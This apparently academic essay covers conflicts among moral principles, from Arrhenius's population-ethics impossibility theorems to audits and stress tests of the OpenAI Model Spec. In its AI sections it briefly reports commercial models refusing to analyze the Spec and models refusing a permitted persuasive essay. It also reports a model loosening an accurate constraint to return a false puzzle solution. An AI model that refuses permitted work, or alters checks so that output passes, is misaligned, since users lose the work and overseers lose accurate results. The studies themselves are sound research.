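Moral philosophers have no specification to check a principle against, but they have argued for decades about which of several conflicting principles to give up. In population ethics, which compares possible futures with different numbers of people, they have also proved which principles conflict, so we can compare their reasons for rejecting a principle with the blame scores. Some philosophers, though, deny that a conflict is a reason to give up any principle.

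### Can sound principles conflict?

Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in all the circumstances of that world. One of her examples is a card game in which black cards beat red cards and high cards beat low cards. When a red ten meets a black three, the black three wins under the first rule and the red ten wins under the second. But with a lucky shuffle no such pair comes up, so the rules are consistent by Marcus's definition. A moral dilemma can also result from bad luck. Someone who has promised to finish a paper by tonight and to have dinner with a friend could have kept both promises if the paper had gone faster.

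This places the source of a conflict partly in the circumstances, which the distribution axiom for blame measures does not allow. But Marcus's test is easy to pass. The assistant's four rules pass it because there could be a world in which stock is always low, every assistant is human and no treatment has side effects, yet R1, R2 and R3 are still bad rules for this company.

W. D. Ross had given a different answer in 1930. For Ross, keeping a promise is a prima facie duty, meaning it counts in favor of an act but a weightier duty can override it. If finishing the paper matters more, the person should finish it and apologize to the friend. The two prima facie duties do not contradict each other, and neither needs rewording. Ross offered no general ranking of duties and left the weighing to judgment in each case.

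Bernard Williams thought that some conflicts remain even after the weighing. They lead to a contradiction in four steps:

1. The person ought to finish the paper, and ought to go to dinner.
2. Anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both.
3. Anyone who ought to do both can do both.
4. The person cannot do both.

Williams rejected step 2, which logicians call agglomeration. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) defends Williams's view that moral conflicts depend on circumstances but considers rejecting every use of agglomeration too crude. Someone who ought to bring a pen and ought to bring paper surely ought to bring both. Bas van Fraassen argued in 1973 that unresolved conflicts also undermine the idea that what ought to be is always what is better on the whole.

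On the other side, McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, argues that an adequate moral theory must rule out genuine dilemmas. Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, adopts a similar condition from Jan Österberg: in any situation, it must be logically possible to avoid acting wrongly. This condition seems right for principles meant to guide action. If every possible reply breaks a rule, an assistant still has to do something, and knowing that the rules would be compatible in another world doesn't help. But it needs only a way to choose in that situation, so it may be enough to give one rule priority or add an exception, without deleting a rule.

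### Four claims about population

Luck cannot explain a conflict between principles about which possible futures are better, because those comparisons hold whatever the actual circumstances are. The best-known example is the mere addition paradox, which Derek Parfit published in 1984. In a version with numbers, a life with a welfare of 0 is neutral for the person living it, and a life at 1 or 2 is barely worth living.

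| Population | People and welfare | Total welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 billion at 100 | 100 billion | 100 |
| Mixed | 1 billion at 100, 999 billion at 1 | 1,099 billion | 1.1 |
| Large | 1,000 billion at 2 | 2,000 billion | 2 |

Each of these four claims looks reasonable:

- Quality: Small is better than Large.
- Mere addition: Mixed is not worse than Small, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living.
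- Equality: Large is better than Mixed, because it has the same number of people, a higher average and no inequality.
- Transitivity: if one population is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

By quality, equality and transitivity, Small is better than Mixed, which contradicts mere addition.

Any three of the four claims are compatible. Someone who ranks populations by total welfare rejects only quality, someone who ranks them by average welfare rejects only mere addition, and someone who ranks them by their best-off person rejects only equality. One can also keep these three comparisons and reject transitivity. The four claims therefore form one minimal conflict, and each gets 1/4 of the blame. Philosophers, however, doubt some of the claims more than others.

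Those who reject quality accept what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population with very high welfare, some population of people with very low positive welfare is better. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, lists Mackie, Hare, Tännsjö and Ryberg among them. Tännsjö suggests that many ordinary lives, perhaps including our own, are barely worth living, so Large may be less grim than it sounds. Arrhenius replies that the objection is to the claim that Large is better than Small, not to how bad life in Large would be.

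Mere addition has more opponents. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson would reject it rather than accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Fehige holds that it is wrong to create anyone who will have even one unfulfilled preference. Parfit wrote that most people find it easy to believe that adding lives barely worth living makes things worse.

Blackorby and colleagues subtract a "critical level" from each person's welfare before summing. If the level is 5, Small is worth 95 billion and Large is worth minus 3,000 billion. But adding a hundred people at a welfare of 1 then lowers the value of a population by 400, while adding ten people at minus 10 lowers it by only 150. The theory therefore implies that it would be better to add the ten people who suffer than the hundred with positive welfare. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, calls this the Sadistic Conclusion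 and counts it heavily against the theory.

Hardly anyone rejects equality, but in 1991 Theodore Sider devised a formula that violates it. The formula counts the best-off person's welfare in full, multiplies the next person's by a fraction k, the next by k², and so on. If k is 1/2, two people at 10 are worth 15, while one at 14 and one at 4 are worth 16, even though the second pair has less total welfare. Because of results like this, Sider did not endorse the formula.

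Temkin and Rachels have argued against transitivity. One reason is that different considerations may matter in different comparisons. For example, equality may matter when we compare Large with Mixed but not when we compare Mixed with Small. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better". If we hold transitivity fixed for that reason, the other three claims get 1/3 each.

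Arrhenius also replies by restating the conditions as claims about which choices are wrong. The restated conditions do not depend on transitivity, but in some situations they make every available option wrong. Marcus could still call them consistent, since there may be a world in which nobody faces such a situation. Arrhenius finds little comfort in treating these situations as dilemmas.

These philosophers judge a claim by what else they would have to accept if they gave it up. They object to the critical-level theory because of what it implies about the ten people who suffer, and to Sider's formula because of what it implies about the unequal pair. Neither implication changes the conflict among the four claims, so neither could change a blame score.

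### Arrhenius's sixth theorem

Someone can escape the paradox by rejecting mere addition, which many people already doubt. Arrhenius therefore looked for conflicts among conditions that are harder to reject, and proved six impossibility theorems. The sixth, which he favors, concerns five conditions. In the list below, a "terrible" life is one that is much worse than neutral.

- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal with everyone in it better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.
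- General Non-Extreme Priority: for any welfare level there is a number n such that, whoever else exists, n excellent lives and one life at that level are at least as good as n lives barely worth living and one life slightly above that level.
- Non-Elitism: if one person's welfare falls slightly and enough worse-off people rise to that person's new level, the result is at least as good as before. (Everyone else's welfare must lie within the same range.)
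- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of terrible lives such that adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding those terrible lives.
- Weak Quality Addition: there is some number of terrible lives such that, whoever else exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding those terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

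The last condition differs slightly from Arrhenius's version, in which the number of terrible lives, and how terrible they are, could depend on who else exists. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* corrects a mistake in the original proof. The corrected proof works if we fix the number and severity of the terrible lives before specifying who else exists.

No transitive ranking meets all five conditions. The proof uses a cycle of six populations, each at least as good as the one before. Lives at levels 1, 2 and 3 are all barely worth living.

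1. Start with many excellent lives and some lives at level 3.
2. Replace the lives at level 3 with more excellent lives and some terrible ones. General Non-Extreme Priority allows this, because it can lower each life to a terrible level in small steps, adding excellent lives to make up for each step.
3. Replace the terrible lives with a great many lives at levels 1 and 2, by Weak Non-Sadism.
4. Bring everyone to level 2. If there are enough people at level 1, Non-Elitism allows this.
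5. Raise everyone from level 2 to level 3. By Egalitarian Dominance, this is strictly better.
6. Replace some of the lives at level 3 with excellent lives and some terrible ones, again by General Non-Extreme Priority.

Populations 1 and 6 have a set of lives in common. Population 1 adds excellent lives to that set, while population 6 adds terrible lives and many lives at level 3. Weak Quality Addition implies that population 1 is at least as good as population 6, and population 1 would then have to be better than itself.

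Arrhenius proves that the five conditions conflict, but not that all five are needed for the conflict. If one were unnecessary, it would not deserve a fifth of the blame. All five are needed, because for each condition there is a simple ranking that breaks it and meets the other four.

| Ranking | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| All populations are equally good | Egalitarian Dominance |
| By the welfare of the worst-off person | General Non-Extreme Priority |
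| By the welfare of the best-off person | Non-Elitism |
| By total welfare above a critical level of 5 | Weak Non-Sadism |
| By total welfare | Weak Quality Addition |

(For the third ranking, the "excellent" lives in General Non-Extreme Priority must be better than the one life whose level changes slightly, which Arrhenius's exact wording allows.) The five conditions are therefore a minimal conflict, and each gets 1/5 of the blame.

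That share depends on which assumptions we list. Adding transitivity to the five conditions makes it 1/6. *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics* (Carlson 2015) identifies another unstated assumption, that a finite number of small steps connects any two levels of welfare. Suppose instead that there is a higher good, such as deep friendship, and that no amount of lesser pleasures can equal even a little of it. We could then rank populations by their total of the higher good and use lesser pleasures only to break ties. If excellent lives contain the higher good, lives barely worth living contain only lesser pleasures, and terrible lives have a negative amount of the higher good, this ranking meets all five conditions. Adding Carlson's assumption to the list as well makes each share 1/7.

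### The condition in every theorem

Thomas sets out the conditions of all six theorems together, so we can count how often each one appears.

| Condition | Number of theorems |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | 6 |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | 3 |
| Dominance Addition, Inequality Aversion, Non-Elitism, Weak Non-Sadism | 2 each |
| Quantity, Non-Sadism, Non-Extreme Priority, General Non-Elitism | 1 each |

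Each theorem also includes a ban on some form of the Repugnant Conclusion. The ban has four versions, and none appears in more than two theorems.

Egalitarian Dominance is in the same position as H, the ban on deception. It belongs to every minimal conflict among these conditions, including any not yet found, because a ranking that treats all populations as equally good satisfies all the other conditions. Any blame measure that passes the centrality test must therefore assign it the most blame. It is also the only condition whose removal alone restores consistency.

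Yet Arrhenius calls Egalitarian Dominance "unassailable". Without it, we could say that a world where everyone is miserable is as good as an equally large world where everyone flourishes. It appears in every theorem because it is the only condition that requires one population to be strictly better than another. The rest require only "at least as good", or "not worse" in the case of Dominance Addition. The four claims in the mere addition paradox conflict without Egalitarian Dominance because the equality claim already contains the word "better". Arrhenius's second theorem is a similar paradox with a weaker claim about equality, so its proof needs Egalitarian Dominance.

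Selection also affects which conditions appear in impossibility theorems. Someone who wants to prove a troubling theorem looks for premises that readers will accept, and will use the safest ones repeatedly. A condition that appears in many of these theorems may therefore be one that almost nobody doubts.

### Must a theory avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?

The ban on the Repugnant Conclusion has had a very different reception. *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) has 29 authors, who agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies that conclusion. Some of them think the conclusion is true, others are unsure but think it would matter little, and others think it makes no sense.

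If we count the four versions of the ban as one principle, it appears in all six theorems, as does Egalitarian Dominance. Counting appearances would then make the two equally suspect, so something else must explain why philosophers treat them differently.

The theorems themselves are one possible source of guidance. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, note that every approach to ranking populations has at least one implication that seems counterintuitive, so it would be unreasonable to reject a theory just for having one. But this argument doesn't show which counterintuitive implication to tolerate, and someone could equally use it to defend accepting the Sadistic Conclusion.

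A more specific reason is that people may be bad at imagining large numbers. John Broome argued in 2004 that we should not trust anyone's intuitions about them. Most people probably picture a billion lives and a thousand billion lives in much the same way. If so, they would prefer Small to Large whether or not the extra lives made up for the lower welfare, so their preference is poor evidence that Small is better. An argument that explains why people would hold a belief even if it were false is called a debunking argument.

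This one casts doubt on the ban, and perhaps on Weak Non-Sadism, because both make claims about any number of lives barely worth living. It casts little doubt on Egalitarian Dominance, which seems just as clear for two people as for two billion. Arrhenius agrees that intuitions about infinite populations are unreliable but sees no similar reason to distrust those about finite ones. But a population of a thousand billion is finite and still very hard to picture, so his reply seems too quick.

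Dropping the ban would not resolve every conflict. Ranking by total welfare also leads to what Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A billion people at minus 100 and 201 billion people at 1 have a total welfare of 101 billion, more than Small's. Someone could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject this one by giving suffering extra weight. The sixth theorem uses a condition only slightly stronger than a ban on the Very Repugnant Conclusion, so the theorem remains a problem for anyone who takes that view.

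Simon Knutsson thinks that population ethics does have satisfactory answers, and traces the disagreement mainly to differences in intuitions and background ideas. For example, people differ over whether happiness can counterbalance other people's suffering. Anyone who denies that it can will reject General Non-Extreme Priority, so the sixth theorem is not a problem for them.

Arrhenius sees three responses to the theorems: abandon a condition, conclude that our moral beliefs are not justified, or explain why the theorems do not matter for moral justification. He cannot accept the first two and has no proposal for the third. *Impossible Ethics* discusses a more radical idea, that the theorems count against moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of us. If morality is instead a tool that people use for various purposes, the best tool might be inconsistent.

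### Reflective equilibrium

Most of these arguments follow a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. A person starts with judgments about cases and looks for principles that account for them. When a judgment and a principle conflict, the person revises whichever seems less credible, and continues until the judgments and principles fit together. Any of them can still be revised later.

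Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun published a formal model of the method in 2021. It starts with a set of initial commitments, then alternates between choosing the best theory for the current commitments and adjusting the commitments to that theory. It stops when neither changes. A result is judged by how well the theory accounts for the commitments, how systematic the theory is, and how faithful the final commitments are to the initial ones.

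We can apply a much simpler scheme of the same kind to the assistant. A reviewer thinks the lie about stock is acceptable but the lies about being human and about side effects are wrong. We score a theory by the share of these verdicts it matches, plus 1 divided by its number of principles.

- H alone gets two of the three verdicts right and scores 2/3 + 1, or 5/3.
- "Say whatever sells most" gets one right and scores 4/3, assuming that all three lies increase sales.
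- A list of three separate rules, one for each verdict, gets them all right but also scores only 4/3.

The reviewer adopts H. If fitting the theory matters more than keeping the original verdicts, the reviewer then decides that the lie about stock is wrong too, and nothing further changes.

A second reviewer differs only in thinking that the lie about being human is also acceptable. Now "say whatever sells most" scores 5/3 and H scores 4/3, so this reviewer adopts the sales rule and comes to approve of lying to the patient. Both reviewers end with one principle that fits all their verdicts, having kept two of their three original verdicts. The scheme gives these opposite results the same score.

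Richard Brandt objected to reflective equilibrium in 1979, arguing that making beliefs fit together does not make them credible if they were not credible at the start. A similar problem may keep population ethicists from agreeing, since someone who is most confident in the quality principle and someone who is most confident in the mere addition principle can each build a coherent theory.

Part of the reply is that not every starting judgment should count. Rawls set aside judgments people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. If the second reviewer earns a commission on sales, we have a reason to discount their verdict about the assistant claiming to be human. Without that verdict, the reviewer can no longer arrive at the sales rule.

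A second part, which Norman Daniels developed in 1979, requires principles to fit background theories as well as verdicts on cases. H suggests that the lie to the patient is wrong because the patient has to decide about the treatment, and perhaps about driving home, based on something false. The same explanation covers the shopper, and cases that neither reviewer considered, such as fake reviews and hidden fees. A separate rule for each verdict would not provide this explanation, so H's generality, which raised its blame score, counts in its favor here.

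## Can these methods find the faulty rule in an AI specification?

We made up the honesty example, but AI companies publish real rules for their models in documents called model specifications, which they use to train and evaluate the models. OpenAI has the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. Researchers have begun to search these documents for conflicts.

### Conflicts that authority settles

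OpenAI (2025), in the version of the Model Spec dated October 27, 2025, ranks instructions at five levels of authority, from highest to lowest:

- Root: rules in the Spec that nobody can override in a conversation.
- System: rules that OpenAI sets but can vary, for example by the user's age.
- Developer: instructions from people who build products on OpenAI's models.
- User: instructions from the person using the product.
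- Guideline: defaults that context alone can override. If a user asks for a realistic pirate, the guideline against swearing no longer applies.

The Spec also contains default rules at the developer and user levels. An instruction at a higher level overrides one at a lower level, and a later message overrides an earlier one at the same level.

Suppose H, the ban on deception, is a root rule, and a shop gives the assistant R1, R2 and R3 as developer instructions. H then overrides any of them it conflicts with, as it does when it is a fixed commitment, but only because someone decided to rank honesty highest.

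But two rules in the Spec can have the same level, and neither is in a later message. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction, which favors rules that forbid actions over rules that require them. If all four of the assistant's rules were root rules, an assistant that stayed silent would obey H and break the three bad rules, which is the right result. In the twin example, though, silence obeys U, the ban on upsetting people, and the hiker keeps walking toward the flooded path. This tiebreaker is right about H and wrong about U, the reverse of the blame measures.

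In a separate explanation of its approach, OpenAI adds that the preamble should help when it is unclear how to apply the Spec. That may settle some cases, but OpenAI's broad goals include empowering users and preventing serious harm, and the company accepts that its goals can also conflict.

### Searching the text for conflicts

Xie and colleagues audited the version of August 18, 2026, looking for pairs of rules that have the same level and cannot both be followed in some situation. They worked in four steps:

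1. They divided the text into rules. The Spec already had labels on 279 principles, and they labeled another 126, which made 405. They kept each rule in English, along with its level, the situation it covers, and any examples or exceptions needed to interpret it.
2. They grouped related rules. There are 81,810 possible pairs of 405 rules, or 27,589 if both rules must have the same level, and most pairs have nothing to do with each other. Sorting the rules by topic and level produced 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules.
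3. They had Claude Opus 5 search each group five times. To report a conflict, the model had to describe a concrete situation, explain why no reply could satisfy both rules, and explain why nothing else in the Spec resolved the problem.
4. Two reviewers checked each report independently, then discussed any disagreements.

The model reported 13 different conflicts, and the reviewers confirmed five. The search cost $55.62, or about $11 per confirmed conflict. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the five and began discussing them internally. Commercial models often refused to analyze the document in depth while it mentioned OpenAI and its products, so Xie and colleagues replaced those names with invented ones.

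They also tried five simpler methods, using the same model and the same number of attempts.

| Method | Conflicts reported | Confirmed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the whole Spec to a coding agent | 9 | 0 | $27.66 |
| Give the whole Spec in one prompt | 16 | 0 | $4.92 |
| Check the original text section by section | 10 | 1 | $58.64 |
| Check the extracted rules section by section | 8 | 1 | $63.94 |
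| Check the 32 groups without requiring the three-part evidence | 221 | 3 | $47.46 |
| Full method | 13 | 5 | $55.62 |

When the model was given the whole Spec, it often noticed that two passages were in tension but missed a nearby exception that resolved it. Working section by section revealed only a conflict between two rules in the same section. Without the evidence requirement, 218 of the 221 reports were false alarms, so making the model argue for each conflict seems worthwhile. The difference between three confirmed conflicts and five is too small to be much evidence about which method finds more.

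Nobody knows how many conflicts the Spec contains, so these results do not show how many the full method missed. The number of reports leveled off at the fifth search, but that was the last one. The method looks only for conflicts between pairs, so it would miss any three-way conflict.

### What the five conflicts look like

The legal conflict is between system-level rules, and the other four are between user-level rules.

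| Situation | One rule | The other rule |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants comments added to code that has a syntax error, and wants only the code back | Leave everything else unchanged | Code meant to run should typically have no syntax errors |
| A local law requires an omission and forbids mentioning it | Obey applicable law | Tell the user about anything omitted for legal reasons |
| A user wants a fictional monologue arguing that slavery should be legal | Say clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong | Do not impose a point of view on creative work |
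| A program will read a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" | Translate without comment | Point out false premises |
| A user who has put their child at risk writes, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom" | The assistant may be polite, to avoid making a poor self-image worse | Do not flatter the user |

In the legal case, the two rules are compatible until a government passes a law against disclosing omissions. The easiest repair is to have the assistant disclose an omission unless the law forbids it. But then people living under secret censorship, who most need the disclosure rule, would get censored answers with no warning. OpenAI could instead keep both rules and stay out of countries with such laws. The fault may also be in the law, which is not on the list of rules.

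The code conflict depends partly on how strictly we read the rule about errors. The Spec applies it to "generated" code and includes the word "typically". Someone could argue that the assistant did not generate the user's code and that this is not a typical case, so it should return the code with the error still in it. The user would then have a program that does not run and no explanation, because, as Xie and colleagues point out, the guidance on transforming text rules out a separate note. The assistant could reduce the damage by pointing out the error in one of the explanatory comments the user asked for, so that the user would at least know why the code still does not run.

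The last conflict is doubtful for a different reason. The politeness rule contains the word "may", so it permits reassuring the parent but does not require it. An assistant that declines to do so breaks neither rule, so the pair does not meet Xie and colleagues' own definition, that no behavior can satisfy both. A document that permits and forbids the same reply is still flawed, because the permission is useless, but that is a different problem from leaving the assistant with no acceptable reply. Keeping the rules in English was supposed to prevent mistakes like turning a "may" into a requirement.

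### Ten rules with the same score

The five pairs contain ten different rules, so each rule gets a Shapley share of 1/2 from its only conflict, and all ten tie.

Other measures give different numbers, but each still scores all the rules equally. Each rule belongs to one conflict, and removing it frees both itself and its partner. Every minimal repair removes one rule from each pair, so each rule scores 1/5 on Mu's measure. Dividing the drastic measure among the rules gives each 1/10, and the measure that passes all thirteen tests gives each 1/4. No measure based only on the pattern of conflicts could give the rules different scores, because swapping the two rules in a pair, or swapping one pair with another, leaves that pattern unchanged.

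There are 32 minimal repairs, and the blame scores give no reason to prefer one over another. Because of ties in the scores, contraction guided by blame would delete all ten rules, including the one about obeying the law.

Counting how often each conflict comes up in real conversations would not break the ties within pairs, because every occurrence involves both rules. It could help OpenAI decide which conflict to fix first. Requests to comment on broken code probably come up more often than laws against admitting censorship, so the code conflict would get a higher total.

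Combining two of the ten rules would break the tie for a bad reason, because the assistant would still have to do the same things. Both rules concern text that the assistant transforms. One is to leave the rest unchanged, and the other is to add no comment. If they became "do exactly the transformation requested and nothing else", the combined rule would belong to two conflicts and score 1, twice as much as any other.

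### An exception or a priority?

Xie and colleagues say that neither rule in the code conflict is defective on its own. That seems right, since people who ask for comments usually don't want other changes, and people who ask for code usually want it to run. If neither rule is defective, a blame measure has no faulty rule to find, and the useful question is whether to add an exception to one of them or decide which takes priority.

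Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, argue for giving rules priorities. In one of their examples, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth would endanger a life, and lying would break the truthfulness rule. Their program gives protecting life a priority of 100 and truthfulness 50, so it chooses the lie. The truthfulness rule needs no exception for saving a life, and the program still records the lie as a violation, so a reviewer can see which rule it broke.

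The program first counts how many of the highest-priority rules each possible action breaks. If the counts are equal, it goes down a level, and it stops at the first level where they differ. If the actions tie at every level, it reports that the rules do not determine an answer, so that a person can decide or add a rule.

For the code conflict, returning the code with the error breaks one user-level rule and correcting it breaks the other, so the program would report a tie if nothing else separates the two replies. This is much better than deleting both rules. But counting violations within a level still causes a problem in the honesty example. If all four rules have the same priority, three honest answers break R1, R2 and R3, while three lies break only H, so the program would select the lies. Splitting H into three bans would produce a tie.

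A fixed order between two rules can also be too crude. If translating without comment always takes priority over pointing out false premises, a program will handle the wrong answers in a geography quiz properly, but it will also translate dosage instructions with an extra zero without a warning. Reversing the order would protect the patient, but the program would then point out the wrong answers in the quiz. Drechsler and Plump could handle both cases by adding a higher-priority rule against serious harm, which is already on their sample list. That only works if the program identifies the dosage as dangerous. They acknowledge that it receives descriptions such as "causes serious harm" from another part of the system and cannot check whether they fit the situation.

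For the translation conflict, a high-priority general rule about harm seems better than an exception, because it would also cover many other conflicts and because exceptions scattered through a document of 405 rules are easy to miss, as the model's false alarms showed. An exception seems better for the code conflict. A teacher may have put the error in the code as an exercise, so correcting it should not always come first. The exception could require the assistant to leave the error in place but mark it in a comment.

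Engineers have used similar rankings for autonomous machines. Drechsler and Plump describe work by Dennis and colleagues, who ranked a machine's available plans by ethical principles and verified that it picks the best plan under the stated policy. Drechsler and Plump also mention Ghosh and Smith, who classified a drone's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and checked its behavior against those categories. Such checks can reveal that a machine breaks its policy or that parts of the policy conflict, but they take the principles as given.

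### The October revision

OpenAI released a new version of the Model Spec about ten weeks after the one that Xie and colleagues audited. It reorganized the guidance around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*), which are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style.

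The audit covers only the August version, so it does not show whether the five conflicts remain in later versions. Putting two conflicting rules under new headings does not resolve the conflict. To do that, OpenAI would have had to reword or delete one of the rules, add an exception, or move one to a different level.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. He also points out that the five values often conflict. The revised Spec does rank some considerations at the same level. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a preference the model infers from context may never override an explicit instruction at the same level or above. But that would not settle the code conflict, because both rules are explicit.

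A revised specification should be audited again because moving a rule can give it the same authority as a rule it conflicts with, even if nobody changes its main instruction. For example, Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI moved the principle about controlling and communicating side effects from the root level to the user level. In August, this principle would have overridden any user-level rule it conflicted with. Now the two would have the same authority. Another audit should be inexpensive if it costs about as much as the first.

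### Looking for faults in the models' behavior

Another approach is to give models hard cases and see where they disagree. If a specification is unclear or contradictory, models trained on it may have learned different ways to handle the problem. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tried this on a very large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*.

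The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that could only be answered by trading one value off against the other. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve costs, with no caveats. The researchers then added versions in which the user clearly favors one value and removed failed attempts, which left over 410,000 scenarios. They focused on a varied subset of about 300,000.

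Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Claude 4 Opus scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favors it). Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever of the two values divided them more. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

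Three models judged whether the answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec, so that disagreement could be linked to faults in the spec. An answer failed if most of the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | At least one of the five fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
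| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most because if five quite different answers all fail, perhaps no answer could pass. In one such scenario, a request could be dangerous but could also come from a legitimate researcher. Refusing goes against the principle "assume best intentions", and answering goes against the safety restrictions. Zhang and colleagues sorted the scenarios by how much the OpenAI models disagreed, and found that all five failed in 0.7% of the scenarios with the least disagreement and 9.7% of those with the most.

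Xie and colleagues object that models can disagree for reasons unrelated to the text. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which version of the Spec the company used to train a given model, and the models also differ in ability. A fault can also go unnoticed if all the models handle it the same way. For example, if every model quietly corrected the user's code, they would not disagree, but the two rules would still conflict.

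One of Zhang and colleagues' examples supports the objection. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which they treat as a sign of tension between accuracy and presenting all perspectives. But Zhang and colleagues also note that the Spec has a very similar example, in which the assistant should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. If that example covers the essay, an acceptable reply exists and the models failed to give it, so the fault would be in the models or their training rather than in the Spec.

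The judges are another source of uncertainty. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. In the scenarios where the five OpenAI models disagreed most, all five failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's complaint was enough. Some of the disagreement between judges arises because the rules are vague. A parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. One judge accepted it because it contained nothing false, while another thought that leaving out established science was inaccurate. Listing the minimal conflicts here requires first deciding what the accuracy rule means.

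Disagreement among models is a good way to choose which scenarios to examine, but it is weak evidence about what is wrong in any one of them, and it does not show which rule to change. Zhang and colleagues found that "assume best intentions" often conflicts with safety restrictions, so counting conflicts could easily rank it among the worst principles in the Spec. But, as with H, a high count would partly reflect how widely the principle applies.

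### Does it help to show a model the conflict?

Minimal conflicts might help a language model find the faulty rule, even if they cannot identify it by themselves. Sarkar (2026) tested a similar idea in *From Errors to Proofs*, using 77 puzzles about tasks such as scheduling, seating and map coloring. A model translates each puzzle into logical constraints, and a separate program called a solver looks for a solution. If the model misstates a constraint, a solvable puzzle can appear impossible.

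When the solver found no solution, Sarkar gave the model a minimal conflict among its constraints. The model could then correct any constraint that misstated the puzzle. If all the constraints were accurate, it was supposed to leave them unchanged so that the system would report that the puzzle had no solution. A comparison group got the same number of attempts but saw only the solver's message that no solution existed. Fourteen of the puzzles were in fact impossible.

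The weaker of the two models, DeepSeek V3.2, gave a false solution to 11 of the 14 impossible puzzles when it saw only the solver's message, and to 1 when it saw the conflict. In one puzzle, four regions all border one another and only three colors are available. When the model was told only that there was no solution, it loosened the constraint on neighboring regions and returned a map with two neighbors the same color. When it saw that constraint named as the conflict, it recognized that the constraint was accurate and did not change it.

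These results are less impressive than they look. When DeepSeek answered the puzzles directly, without a solver or any repairs, it gave no false solutions. The repair process had created most of the problem that the minimal conflicts then fixed. The conflicts barely helped the stronger model, Gemma 4, which got 69 puzzles right instead of 68. It got 76 right when it just reasoned through the puzzles in words.

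The study also does not measure how often a model changed the right constraint, because Sarkar scored only the final answers. In one example, a model did change the right one. The puzzle was a roster for six workers, and the minimal conflict contained seven constraints, which were a shift limit for each worker and a requirement for the final day. The model had made the final-day requirement stricter than the puzzle did, and it found and corrected this mistake by comparing the constraints with the puzzle's text. Shapley scores could not have identified the mistake, because all seven constraints have the same share, 1/7.

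A model could check in the same way whether H and R1 each accurately state what the company wants. If the company does want the assistant to lie about stock, both rules pass the check, and the model should report the conflict and leave both in place. Reporting the conflict would still be useful because it would stop the model from quietly dropping H to make the list consistent, but someone would then have to decide which rule to give up.

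### Blame scores are still untested on real specifications

None of the three studies tests Shapley-style blame on an AI system's values. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues calculated blame scores, and Sarkar studied puzzles.

A test would need a specification with known faults, so researchers could plant bad rules in a sound list and check whether those rules score highest. The method would appear to work if they planted one sweeping bad rule like U, but it would fail if they planted several narrow ones like R1, R2 and R3. To make the test realistic, researchers would need to know which kind of mistake specification writers usually make, and five confirmed conflicts with no rule in common are too few to show that.
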